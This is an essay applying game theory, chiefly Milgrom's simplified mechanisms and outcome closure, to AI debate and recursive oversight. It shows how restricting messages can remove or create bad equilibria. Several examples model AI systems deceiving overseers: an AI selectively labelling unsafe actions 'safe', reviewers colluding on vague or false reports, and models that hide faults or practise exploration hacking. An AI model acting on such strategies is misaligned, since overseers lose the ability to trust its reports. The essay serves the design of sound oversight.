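# Restricting what AI agents may say or do in debate and oversight games to remove bad equilibria

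## Debate and oversight games and their bad equilibria

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, and the training process rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for methods of human feedback that keep working when the AI system knows more than the person giving the feedback. Another is recursive oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other, often stronger, AI systems, possibly through several levels.

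In both debate and oversight games, the designer decides who may say or do what and which results earn a reward, and hopes that the rewards favour honest play. But a game can have more than one equilibrium, and in some of them the overseer reaches a wrong verdict or learns nothing useful. Forbidding some messages or actions may remedy this. Economists have a theory of when forbidding messages does no harm, though very little published work applies it to the oversight of AI.

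### The game theory in brief

A mechanism is the set of rules of a game, which specify the messages or actions each agent may choose and the outcome and rewards that follow from each combination. The set of messages open to an agent is its message space. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids, and the rules determine the winner and the price from them. In an oversight game, the messages are answers, arguments or reports, and the rules determine the verdict and the reward. The forum post *alignment as equilibrium design* illustrates the idea with human judges. A legal system pays judges well and holds them to account so that colluding with criminals is against their interests, rather than relying on them to have flawless character. Changing the pay or penalties would change the game and the behaviour to expect from the judges.

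An agent's strategy specifies what it will send in every situation it may face. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Training usually gets a system only near a Nash equilibrium, so the looser ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone, also matters. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players use mixed strategies, which are plans that randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some reply, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each move with probability one third.

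A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains the other loses. All its equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, a standard theorem that Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use in their analysis of debate. The equilibria are also interchangeable: a player can take its strategy from one equilibrium while the opponent takes its own from another, and the result is again an equilibrium. Both facts come out of one line. Write u(s, t) for the first player's payoff when the first player uses s and the second uses t, and suppose that (s, t) and (s′, t′) are both equilibria. Then

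u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) ≥ u(s′, t′) ≥ u(s, t′) ≥ u(s, t).

The first and third steps hold because the first player is already doing the best it can against t and t′. The second and fourth hold because the second player, who wants u to be small, is doing the best it can against s′ and s. The chain ends where it began, so all four numbers are equal. This makes u(s, t′) both the highest value the first player can get against t′ and the lowest the second player can get against s. Neither player can gain by switching strategies, so (s, t′) is also an equilibrium.

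This is reassuring for the players, but less so for a third party who watches the game to learn something, because the theorem concerns only the players' payoffs.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents debate a question before a human judge. Each agent first states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "choose the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to maximise its own chance of winning. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, since each picks its own answer. After training, the agents can answer questions without a debate.

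In the paper's running example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of objection and reply without listing everything that bears on the choice. A short debate can stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments because a capable opponent will steer toward any weak point in an agent's case.

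Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below some huge x. Alice claims a total and splits it into a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob names it. She splits that half again, he again names a false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that in an idealised version, where the judge is limited to polynomial time and the agents have unlimited computing power, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

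When the judge is a person rather than a polynomial-time algorithm, debate relies on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, Irving and colleagues write, one can hope that both agents try to tell the truth in *all* Nash equilibria of the game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also treats the relative ease of telling the truth as debate's central assumption, and asks whether it holds beyond easily checked facts.

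A model of the game can treat the judge as part of the rules or as a player, and the choice affects which equilibria exist. Kovařík and Carey prefer the first option, in which the judge is a fixed procedure that turns a transcript into rewards. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts debate's passive judge with a human who is an active strategic player. A judge who is a player has goals and adapts to the agents' behavior, so an equilibrium has to include the judge's strategy as well as the agents' strategies.

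Even with a fixed judge, answers that are equally good for the debaters can differ in accuracy. Kovařík and Carey study a toy model called feature debate, in which the world is a long list of numbers, its features, and the question asks for the value of some function of them. Each debater names an answer, then they take turns truthfully revealing N features each. The judge computes an average estimate from the features it has seen, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate does better. The best answers are all those in an interval whose ends are the estimates that optimal play produces when the debater pushing for a high value moves first and when it moves second. If the function depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the interval shrinks to the true value. In shorter debates it may not shrink, and the debaters then do equally well with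 any answer in it, even though some are further from the truth than others.

### How recursive oversight works

Debate is recursive in one sense. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debaters who narrow the dispute to one sub-problem after another, so that the human judge rules only on the last. Other proposals use recursion across successive AI systems. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate, use those assistants to help evaluate a more capable system, and repeat. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of an AI system, and the next system learns to match the combined answer.

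At one level of such a scheme, a worker system might write a program that two reviewer systems read, each reporting "sound" or "faulty". A human overseer who cannot read the program then accepts or rejects it based on the reports. The worker earns a reward if the overseer accepts. The reviewers earn rewards too, perhaps for agreeing with each other or with a later spot check. This game has three AI players and need not be zero-sum, so neither the equal-value property nor interchangeability is guaranteed.

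### Why one honest equilibrium is not enough

A theorem that honesty is an equilibrium shows that an agent gains nothing by lying when the others are honest, but it doesn't establish what happens when the others lie. Many results about debate-like games are of this kind or concern the best equilibrium. For instance, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a judge who hears an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. In one equilibrium, the expert reports the truth and the quack guesses at random, and no more elaborate exchange between the two could give the judge a better equilibrium. However, the judge can't make them play this equilibrium.

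Whether an equilibrium can contain lying can depend on whether honesty strictly beats it. Irving and colleagues hope that agents are honest in "all Nash equilibria", and this follows from interchangeability under certain assumptions. Suppose that the judge is a fixed rule that treats both seats alike, and that some honest strategy h wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy and at least half the time against every other honest one. Then h against h is an equilibrium in which each side wins half the time. If an agent lied with positive probability in some other equilibrium, its strategy would also form an equilibrium with h, and so would win half the time against h. But by assumption it wins less than half, so no equilibrium contains lying. If h were only assumed to win at least half the time against dishonest strategies, the argument would fail, because a dishonest strategy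 that wins exactly half the time against h can be part of an equilibrium. For the same reason, even a dominant strategy, one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does, does not by itself exclude other equilibria, because other strategies may tie with it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a guarantee of this kind, with honest play as a dominant strategy.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes oversight as a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy from oversight as a check that catches false statements at the time of use. In training, the designer writes the rules but does not choose which equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium, the learning algorithm finds. The designer also cannot discard bad equilibria by looking at the answers, because these games are meant for cases where people cannot verify the answers.

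Buhl and colleagues build this requirement into their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it needs four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any approximate global equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
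3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat larger bound ε.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The equilibrium is between whole policies across all debates, so the policies can be in equilibrium even if one loses an occasional debate. The second claim covers every approximate equilibrium, including all the exact ones. If the designers could show only that some equilibrium was accurate, they would also need to show that training reaches that one. The first claim is already hard to establish. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule it out robustly.

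### Uninformative play

In the simplest bad equilibrium, the agents say nothing of substance and the judge ignores them. Economists know it from cheap talk, the study of messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify, which goes back to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In a standard version, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen action and the one that player wanted.

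In one equilibrium, the sender reports "low" when the number is under 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is midway between the two responses, so the sender is indifferent between the reports and the cut-off holds. In another equilibrium, the sender's message is unrelated to the number and the receiver always chooses 0.5. The receiver's average loss is about 0.031 in the first and 0.083 in the second. The sender also does better in the first, but neither player can escape the second by changing strategy alone. The messages contain no information for the receiver to use, and if the sender made them informative, the receiver would still choose 0.5.

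The same reasoning covers any number of agents. Suppose each agent chooses its message without regard to what it knows, and the judge acts on its prior beliefs whatever it hears. The judge is replying optimally because the messages carry no information, and so are the agents because no message changes the judge's action. This is true for any set of available messages, so when the judge chooses best replies, no restriction on messages that don't directly affect payoffs can remove this babbling equilibrium. A restriction can, however, remove informative equilibria. For example, if only one message is permitted, it can't convey anything about what the agents know, so only babbling is possible.

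Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) extend this point to competitive AI debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Each debater argues an assigned side and cares only about the verdict. The paper shows that an uninformative equilibrium exists whatever rule the judge follows, so in the worst case the judge does no better than without the debate. If both debaters know the truth, the equal-value property implies that every equilibrium is uninformative. The debaters can say the same things and have the same aims whether the claim is true or false, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. The game's single value is the probability of a "true" verdict, so a true claim and a false one are equally likely to get that verdict.

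This objection to debate rests on the strong assumption that truth makes no difference to what an agent can say or to how the judge receives it. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie contradicts that assumption. In the debate over primes, the judge can check arithmetic that exposes a false count. In other debates, the agents can reveal evidence that nobody can forge. Conversely, Irving and colleagues remark that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never gets to see the coin. Whether restricting messages can help at all therefore depends first on whether the truth affects what agents can say or how the judge receives it.

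Chen and colleagues also had language models debate whether other models' answers contained errors. In four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model alone, on a measure that weights caught errors heavily. An ideal judge would have lost nothing by ignoring the transcripts, but invented evidence and overconfident claims swayed the actual judges. The models were only prompted, not trained to an equilibrium, so the result shows how debate can mislead a weak judge but does not identify the game's equilibrium.

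Actual models may also fail to behave as the equilibrium predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested language models as the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, against a receiver that uses statistics to estimate what each message has meant on average. Shading the truth gains the sender nothing here, because the receiver corrects for it. A fully honest sender does better than one who plays the two-word equilibrium (in the example above, it loses 0.01 on average instead of 0.041). The models mostly understood the game but did not adopt the equilibrium unprompted. The equilibrium describes a sender and a receiver who each respond optimally to the other, so it need not predict how a sender will behave with an overseer who only keeps statistics.

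### False rebuttals without end

Abram Demski's forum essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* examines the consequences when some messages persuade the judge whether or not they are true. One AI opens with a proposal, and then the two AIs take turns to rebut or concede. After each turn, the human judge assesses the new argument as if nobody would answer it. If a rebuttal is convincing, its speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding earns nothing. In Demski's example, one AI advises spending a found $100 on a kitten. The other objects that the owner may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second then concedes.

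The penalty of 2 is meant to discourage lying. Suppose the debate stops after any turn with probability p. A false rebuttal earns 1 immediately, but unless the debate then stops, a true rebuttal follows and deducts 2. The expected score from lying is therefore 1 − 2(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. With a penalty of 1, it would be p, so a losing debater would always prefer to lie in the hope of having the last word. Honest play is therefore an equilibrium under the heavier penalty, provided every false argument has a true rebuttal that the opponent will find.

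If every argument, including true ones, also has a false rebuttal that convinces the judge, honest play is still an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. In another, the first AI rebuts whatever it hears and the second always concedes. With p at 0.1, the second AI would gain 1 from a rebuttal and then lose 2 with probability 0.9, for an average of −0.8, so it does better by conceding. The first AI's opening proposal therefore stands, whether true or false. The overseer gets no warning from the transcript, because players in the honest equilibrium also concede as soon as they are allowed to, as Demski notes.

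After an exchange in the comments with a reader named Rohin, Demski added a note calling this analysis "pretty weird" and conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a zero-sum one. Rohin's objection applies to any scoring rule based on the judge's reactions. If every argument has a convincing rebuttal, the structure of the game does not distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Any honest strategy then has an equivalent that is sometimes dishonest, so no such rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. If false rebuttals run out before the debate ends, however, the honest side gets the last word and honesty is the unique equilibrium. Demski still hopes that, even if false rebuttals always exist, they are harder to find, so that training might reach the honest equilibrium first. That would be a claim about learning and would not change the equilibria. A related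 problem is the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that the opponent, despite knowing it is wrong, cannot find the faulty step in reasonable time.

### Reviewers who agree on a useless report

When nobody can check reviewers' work, an overseer can reward them for agreeing, since two honest reviewers who see the same fault will file matching reports. Suppose one program in five is faulty and each of two reviewers, looking independently, judges correctly nine times in ten. Each scores 1 if the reports match and 0 if they do not. Honest reporting is an equilibrium. A reviewer who sees a fault expects the other to report one with probability about 0.65, and a reviewer who sees none expects the other to report "sound" with probability about 0.88, so each does best to report what it saw. Honest reports match 82% of the time. Always writing "sound" is also an equilibrium, and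 it gives both reviewers a higher score because their reports always match, but the overseer learns nothing from them.

Chen and colleagues find something similar in debates whose participants seek consensus. Agents that gain from agreeing filter out disagreements that would have changed the judge's decision. In their experiments, a strong model paired with a weaker one tended to give up its correct judgment, and the pair performed at about the average of the two models' individual performance.

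Agreement on a wrong answer can even be the only equilibrium outcome. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), agents announce answers one after another and then present evidence to a human, who naively adds it up. The human settles on an answer and picks one of its backers at random to receive the reward. Suppose there are three agents and two possible answers, and the agents have a very slight preference for the human to be wrong. Two backers are enough to win. If the first two agents disagree, the third has the same chance of the reward on either side, so its slight preference leads it to choose the wrong answer. If the first agent tells the truth, the second therefore has a one-in-two chance of the reward if it gives the wrong answer, but only a one-in-three chance if it agrees with the first, because the third will then agree too. The second would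 thus choose the wrong answer, and the first, expecting to lose if it tells the truth, gives the wrong answer as well. All three announce the wrong answer. With an even number of agents, and a truth that is slightly easier to argue for, the same backward reasoning leads all of them to the right answer.

Better motives would not necessarily remove bad equilibria. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters, without a judge, who value true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. In some equilibria of the model, each debater leaves the other to do the refuting, and giving more weight to truth sometimes leads to an equilibrium with fewer true beliefs.

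### The proposal to restrict messages

Debate designers routinely restrict messages. In Kovařík and Carey's framework, the designer chooses the legal answers, the language of the debate and the arguments allowed at each point. They observe that software can enforce a ban on repeating a phrase, but a ban on rephrasing an old point needs a judge.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that making a dishonest debater commit to a claim at the start can help the honest one win. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels revealed, the honest program won 59.7% of games when the liar could leave its false digit open, and 85.2% when it had to name one at the start. With six pixels, the figures were 74.4% and 88.9%. These results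 are encouraging, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of removing messages, because the rule for winning also changed. Without the commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The experimenters also assigned the roles, so the experiment tested only how well one lie fares against honest play and did not examine the other equilibria.

The economist Paul Milgrom's theory of simplified mechanisms studies the effect of restricting messages alone. A simplified mechanism forbids some of the original mechanism's messages and leaves the outcomes of all remaining combinations unchanged. This removes every equilibrium that relies on a forbidden message. For example, if the two reviewers could also write "unclear" and had settled on always doing so, forbidding that word would end the arrangement. They could still settle on always writing "sound", which the designer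 cannot forbid without making the reports worthless.

Forbidding a message can also create an equilibrium. Suppose a false claim fails in debate only because the opponent can quote a certain document. If the rules ban quotations, the false claim becomes safe to make. Milgrom's condition for avoiding such new equilibria is called outcome closure. It requires that, when the other agents use permitted messages, an agent can do as well with some permitted message as with any forbidden one.

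In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asks a related question. If an AI system is known to be trying to deceive its overseer, could limiting the form of its messages make it optimal for the system to reveal more? The institute asks this about a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which the sender commits in advance to how its reports will depend on the facts and the receiver knows the commitment. These messages are not cheap talk, so the argument that babbling always survives does not answer the question.

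A small example based on that model shows that restricting an AI's reports can help the overseer. The overseer approves an action if it seems at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. Three in ten actions are safe, and the AI wants every action approved. If the AI can design its reports freely, its best strategy is to label as "safe" every safe action and three in seven of the unsafe ones. An action with that label is then equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the overseer approves it. As a result, 60% of all actions are approved, half of them unsafe, and the overseer errs 30% of the time, as often as if it had rejected everything. Now suppose the AI must choose in advance between handing over complete records for all its actions and staying silent on all of them. Silence would get nothing approved, while full records would get the safe actions approved, so the AI hands over the records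 and the overseer stops making mistakes. The rule has to cover all the actions together. If the AI could choose action by action, it would plan to stay silent on every safe action and three in seven of the unsafe ones. An action without a record would then be equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the overseer would approve it, and 60% of all actions would again be approved. The AI would also gain from falsifying records undetected, so the improvement lasts only as long as the overseer can prevent both falsified records and action-by-action choices.

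## When a restriction adds no new equilibria

When an AI must hand over the records of all its actions or none, it could win more approvals by reporting selectively. It therefore has a reason to break the rule, so someone has to enforce the rule. Other restrictions give nobody a reason to break them. These are the restrictions that add no new equilibria, and Milgrom's theory of simplified mechanisms offers a test for recognising them.

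Forbidding messages removes the equilibria that used them. But Milgrom (2009) points out in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* that it can also add an equilibrium by removing every message that a player would have gained by switching to.

Milgrom came to the question through auctions, where designers have little choice but to restrict messages. In a US auction of 1,132 radio licences, a bidder would have had to submit 2¹¹³² numbers to state a value for every combination of licences. Real auctions accept far shorter messages, so the designer needs to know whether the restriction adds equilibria that the full auction lacks.

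### The definitions and the basic theorem

Let Mᵢ be the set of messages that agent i may send in the original mechanism, and M′ᵢ the smaller set it may send in the simplified mechanism. Let m be a combination of messages, one from each agent, and m₋ᵢ the messages of everyone except agent i. Agent i's payoff is uᵢ(m), or uᵢ(a, m₋ᵢ) when it sends a and the others send m₋ᵢ.

A simplified mechanism is tight if all its equilibria are also equilibria of the original mechanism. In *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, Milgrom (2010) uses a stronger condition that requires, for every ε ≥ 0, each ε-equilibrium of the simplified mechanism to be an ε-equilibrium of the original.

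Tightness is hard to check directly, because the designer would have to find all the equilibria of the restricted game. Outcome closure is easier to check. In the form that Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, give it, closure holds if, for every agent i, every combination m₋ᵢ of *permitted* messages from the others and every message a in Mᵢ, there is a permitted message b with

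uᵢ(b, m₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, m₋ᵢ).

The permitted substitute b may depend on what the others send.

The American scheme that matches new doctors to hospitals satisfies a condition of this kind. A hospital reports how many openings it has and ranks individual doctors, even though it might care about the make-up of the whole class. Milgrom points out that the hospital can obtain any class it could have obtained with a more elaborate report by putting those doctors at the top of its ranking. Which doctors it should put there depends on what everyone else has submitted.

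The proof that closure implies tightness takes four steps.

1. Let m be an equilibrium of the simplified mechanism, and suppose that it is not an equilibrium of the original. Then some agent i gains by switching to some message a, so uᵢ(a, m₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(m).
2. The rules must forbid a. Otherwise agent i could have made the same switch in the simplified mechanism.
3. The other agents' messages all obey the rules, so closure supplies a permitted message b with uᵢ(b, m₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, m₋ᵢ).
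4. Hence uᵢ(b, m₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(m). Agent i gains by switching to b, which the rules allow, so m was not an equilibrium of the simplified mechanism after all.

The argument compares payoffs across the two mechanisms, which is valid only because permitted combinations of messages keep their old outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule that also changes how the judge scores a debate. The argument also assumes that each agent sends one message with certainty, and a stronger condition is needed if agents randomise. Dütting and colleagues note that the same steps work when agents have private information, for ex-post equilibria, in which each agent's strategy remains a best reply whatever private information the others have.

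Tightness also means that at any equilibrium of the restricted game, no agent would gain by sending a forbidden message, even if it could do so undetected. This matters as much for oversight as the first meaning. Dütting and colleagues make this point about one of their restricted auctions, in which bidders never wish afterwards that they had sent a bid the rules excluded. A restriction that is not tight is a blocking restriction. In at least one of its equilibria, an agent would gain by sending a forbidden message, and only enforcement keeps that equilibrium in place.

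The all-or-nothing rule on records is a blocking restriction. Under the rule, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, and it is the one the overseer wants. A restriction that adds any new equilibrium, even a good one, is not tight, so a designer who can rely on enforcement may sometimes prefer a restriction that is not tight.

### A review game with three messages

Suppose two reviewers each report to an overseer on the same faulty program. Each reviewer can send one of three messages. T truthfully names the faulty line and gives an input that makes the program fail, so the overseer can check it. L falsely blames a specific line that works. V is a vague report, such as "some parts may need attention". The game is symmetric, and a reviewer's reward depends on both reports as follows.

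| Own report | Other sends T | Other sends L | Other sends V |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| L | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they resemble the payoffs under a rule that rewards reports of verified faults and gives some credit for agreement. A false report lowers its sender's payoff only when a true report exposes it. A vague report earns nothing if the other report is specific, but earns a fairly high payoff if the other is also vague.

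The best reply to T is T, and the best reply to V is V, so both reviewers sending T and both sending V are equilibria, written (T,T) and (V,V). There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each reviewer sends T with probability 0.2 and V with probability 0.8. If the other reviewer sends T with probability q and V otherwise, sending T earns 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q on average and sending V earns 1.5(1 − q). These are equal when q = 0.2, where each earns 1.2 and sending L earns only 0.6. The overseer wants (T,T), and in (V,V) it learns nothing it can act on.

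No equilibrium uses L, because a reviewer earns more on average by sending T 90% of the time and V the rest, whatever the other player does. This mix earns an average of 1.8 against T or L and 1.05 against V.

Now suppose the overseer forbids V. T is the best message in the whole game against either permitted message, T or L, so closure holds. The only equilibrium of the restricted game is (T,T), because T earns 2 whatever the other reviewer sends and L never earns more than 1. The ban removes the uninformative equilibrium and the mixed one without adding any.

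Forbidding T, by contrast, makes (L,L) an equilibrium. No overseer would forbid T on purpose, but a length limit might do so by accident, since demonstrating a failure takes many more words than blaming a line. Closure fails because the best reply to L in the full game is T, which earns 2, and T is no longer permitted. The best permitted reply is L, which earns 1. Each reviewer would earn more by exposing the other's false report, but the restriction prevents it.

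The table below gives the result of every restriction that applies to both reviewers alike.

| Messages left | Closure | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| T, L, V | original game | (T,T); (V,V); T at 0.2 with V at 0.8 |
| T, V | holds | the same three |
| T, L | holds | (T,T) |
| L, V | fails | (V,V); (L,L), new; L at ⅓ with V at ⅔, new |
| T | holds | (T,T) |
| V | holds | (V,V) |
| L | fails | (L,L), new |

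Forbidding false reports would achieve nothing here, even if the overseer could tell them from true ones, because L appears in no equilibrium as long as T is available. Lying becomes attractive only after a rule removes T, the message that exposes it.

### Restrictions that are almost closed

Real restrictions will rarely satisfy closure exactly. A word limit costs an honest debater a little persuasiveness now and then, and the theorem as stated has nothing to offer once a forbidden message is better by any amount. The proof adapts easily, though. Suppose that, when the others use permitted messages, a forbidden message never gains an agent more than δ over its best permitted one. Let m be an ε-equilibrium of the simplified mechanism, let a be any message of agent i, and let b be agent i's best permitted reply to m₋ᵢ. Then

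uᵢ(a, m₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(b, m₋ᵢ) + δ ≤ uᵢ(m) + ε + δ.

The first step follows from the assumption about δ, and the second holds because no permitted switch gains more than ε. So every ε-equilibrium of the simplified mechanism is an (ε + δ)-equilibrium of the original. When δ is zero, this is the theorem for approximate equilibria.

The bound cannot be improved in general. When the overseer forbids T in the review game, δ is 1, because T earns 2 against L and the best permitted reply earns 1. The new equilibrium (L,L) is an exact equilibrium of the restricted game, so ε is 0. A reviewer who broke the rule there would gain exactly 1, the most the bound allows.

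The bound suits arguments like Buhl and colleagues' safety case, which requires the system to err rarely in *every* approximate equilibrium of the debate game. Suppose a designer had shown this for all 0.05-equilibria of an unrestricted game. A restriction with δ of 0.02 would preserve the guarantee if training reached a 0.03-equilibrium of the restricted game. The restriction therefore leaves less room for imperfect training.

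Without such a guarantee for the original game, a small δ gives much less assurance than it seems to. Suppose T earns only 1.01 against L instead of 2, perhaps because the overseer seldom has time to run the failing input. L still appears in no exact equilibrium of the full game. If a length limit rules out T, δ is only 0.01, but (L,L) is then an equilibrium in which both reviewers lie every time. The bound limits only how much an agent could gain by breaking the rule, not how much the rule can change behaviour or how badly the overseer can be misled.

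### How much the designer must know about the agents' aims

*Simplified Mechanisms with Applications to Sponsored Search and Package Auctions* (Milgrom, 2007) first stated the condition as "best-reply closure", which requires that, whatever permitted messages the others send, at least one of an agent's best replies is also permitted. The problem is that some games have no best replies. Suppose an agent may name any number below 1 and receives the number it names. It has no best reply, because it could always name a higher number. Forbidding numbers below one half therefore violates best-reply closure, even though it does no harm. The version of Dütting and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing messages one at a time. It holds here because, for any number the agent might name, some permitted number is at least as high.

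By December 2008, outcome closure had replaced the earlier condition in the working paper *Simplified Mechanisms with an Application to Sponsored-Search Auctions*. Milgrom's own version does not involve payoffs. It requires that, whatever permitted messages the others send, an agent can use a permitted message to get as close as it likes to any outcome it could bring about with any message at all. If payoffs vary continuously with outcomes, then whenever a message gains strictly more than ε, a permitted message with a nearly identical outcome also gains more than ε, so the earlier proof still works.

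This version leaves payoffs out, so it covers agents with any continuous preferences over their own outcomes, which makes it harder to satisfy. Forbidding V in the review game fails it, because a vague report earns 0 against T, while the permitted messages earn 2 or −1, neither of which is close to 0. This failure doesn't matter for a reviewer who wants more reward, since they would prefer the message that earns 2 to the vague report anyway.

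Perez-Richet (2011), in *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms*, shows that the harder condition is also necessary if the designer knows only that the agents' preferences are continuous. Suppose that, against some permitted messages from the others, an agent's forbidden message leads to an outcome, and none of its permitted messages leads to an outcome within distance r of that one. Suppose also that the agent's payoff is r at that outcome, falls steadily to zero at distance r, and is zero beyond that, while the other agents' payoffs are always zero. In the restricted game, this agent gets zero from every message it can send, so nobody can gain by switching, and those messages from the others form an equilibrium with any permitted message from this agent. In the original game, the agent would gain by switching to the forbidden message, so the restriction has added an equilibrium.

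Perez-Richet also distinguishes tightness, which rules out new ε-equilibria for every ε, from weak tightness, which rules out only new exact equilibria. For the class of all continuous preferences, outcome closure, tightness and weak tightness are equivalent, provided the distance between outcomes can be measured.

The agent in this proof is indifferent to almost everything, but the proof is relevant to trained AI systems because they may not pursue the reward that the designer wrote down. Suppose one reviewer cares more about keeping the overseer ignorant of the fault than about its reward. A vague report would serve that purpose, and perhaps no permitted message would serve it as well. In that case, forbidding V is a blocking restriction for that reviewer, whatever the reward table implies. A designer who is confident that the systems want reward can use the payoff version of closure. Without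 that confidence, the designer would need something closer to Milgrom's version. Few useful restrictions on oversight games seem likely to satisfy that version, since designers often forbid a message precisely to prevent some outcome.

If the designer does know the agents' preferences, closure is a stronger condition than tightness requires. Perez-Richet characterises weak tightness by a simpler property. Whenever a combination of permitted messages is not an equilibrium of the original game, at least one agent must still have a profitable switch among the permitted messages. That agent need not be the one whose profitable switch the rules have forbidden. In his example, the first player chooses a row and the second a column, with the first player's payoff written first.

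| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Down | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The only equilibrium without randomising is Down and Right. Forbidding Left removes the second player's best reply to Up, so best-reply closure fails. At Up and Right, the second player can no longer switch to Left, but the combination is still not an equilibrium because the first player would do better by switching to Down. The ban adds no equilibria elsewhere either.

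This example also shows why checking exact equilibria is not enough. In the original game, the second player could gain 2 at Up and Centre by switching to Left. With Left forbidden, it can gain at most 1, by switching to Right, and the first player cannot gain by switching. Up and Centre is therefore a 1-equilibrium of the restricted game but not of the original. For these fixed payoffs, the restriction is weakly tight but not tight, and a learning process that stops slightly short of equilibrium could end at a new outcome.

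In the review game, forbidding V to just the first reviewer passes both tests. Closure fails, because if the second reviewer sent V, the first would earn 1.5 from V and only 1 from any permitted message. But the second reviewer has no reason to send V, since the first can send only T or L, and against either of these the second earns 0 from V and 2 from T. The only equilibrium is (T,T), even if the reviewers randomise. The ban doesn't create approximate equilibria either, because a second reviewer who sends V always gives up 2, which is more than the 0.5 the first would gain by breaking the rule. So an overseer who can restrict only one of two reviewers may still get the full benefit, as long as the other's reward depends on what the restricted one sends.

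### Dominated messages and closed sets

Game theorists have long simplified games by deleting dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Deleting the dominated strategy while keeping the one that dominates it always satisfies closure, because a player can always switch to the dominating strategy without doing worse. The deletion therefore adds no equilibria, though it may remove some.

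*Persistent Equilibria in Strategic Games* (Kalai and Samet, 1984) includes a small game that shows the benefit. Two players each choose "low" or "high". Each gets 1 if both choose low and nothing otherwise. Both choosing high is an equilibrium because neither can do better by switching alone, even though high is never better than low. Two reviewers who are rewarded only if both flag a fault face the same game, with flagging as low and silence as high. Forbidding silence when a fault is present removes the bad equilibrium and adds no new ones.

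Dominance would not justify the ban on V in the review game. V is a reviewer's best reply when the other sends V, so no message dominates it, even after L is deleted. Repeatedly deleting dominated messages therefore leaves both T and V, and the uninformative equilibrium survives. The ban works because it applies to both reviewers, and neither has a reason to send V when the other cannot.

*Polyequilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2019) studies restrictions of this kind. It requires each excluded strategy to have one permitted substitute that does at least as well against any combination of the others' *permitted* strategies. This is weaker than weak dominance because it ignores what the others could do by breaking the rule, and because the substitute never has to do strictly better. The ban on V meets the requirement, with T as the substitute. Closure is weaker still because it lets the substitute vary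 with what the others send, as in the hospital's ranking. When agents randomise, an agent may not know which of several messages it will face, so it can't match the substitute to the message, and closure alone can fail.

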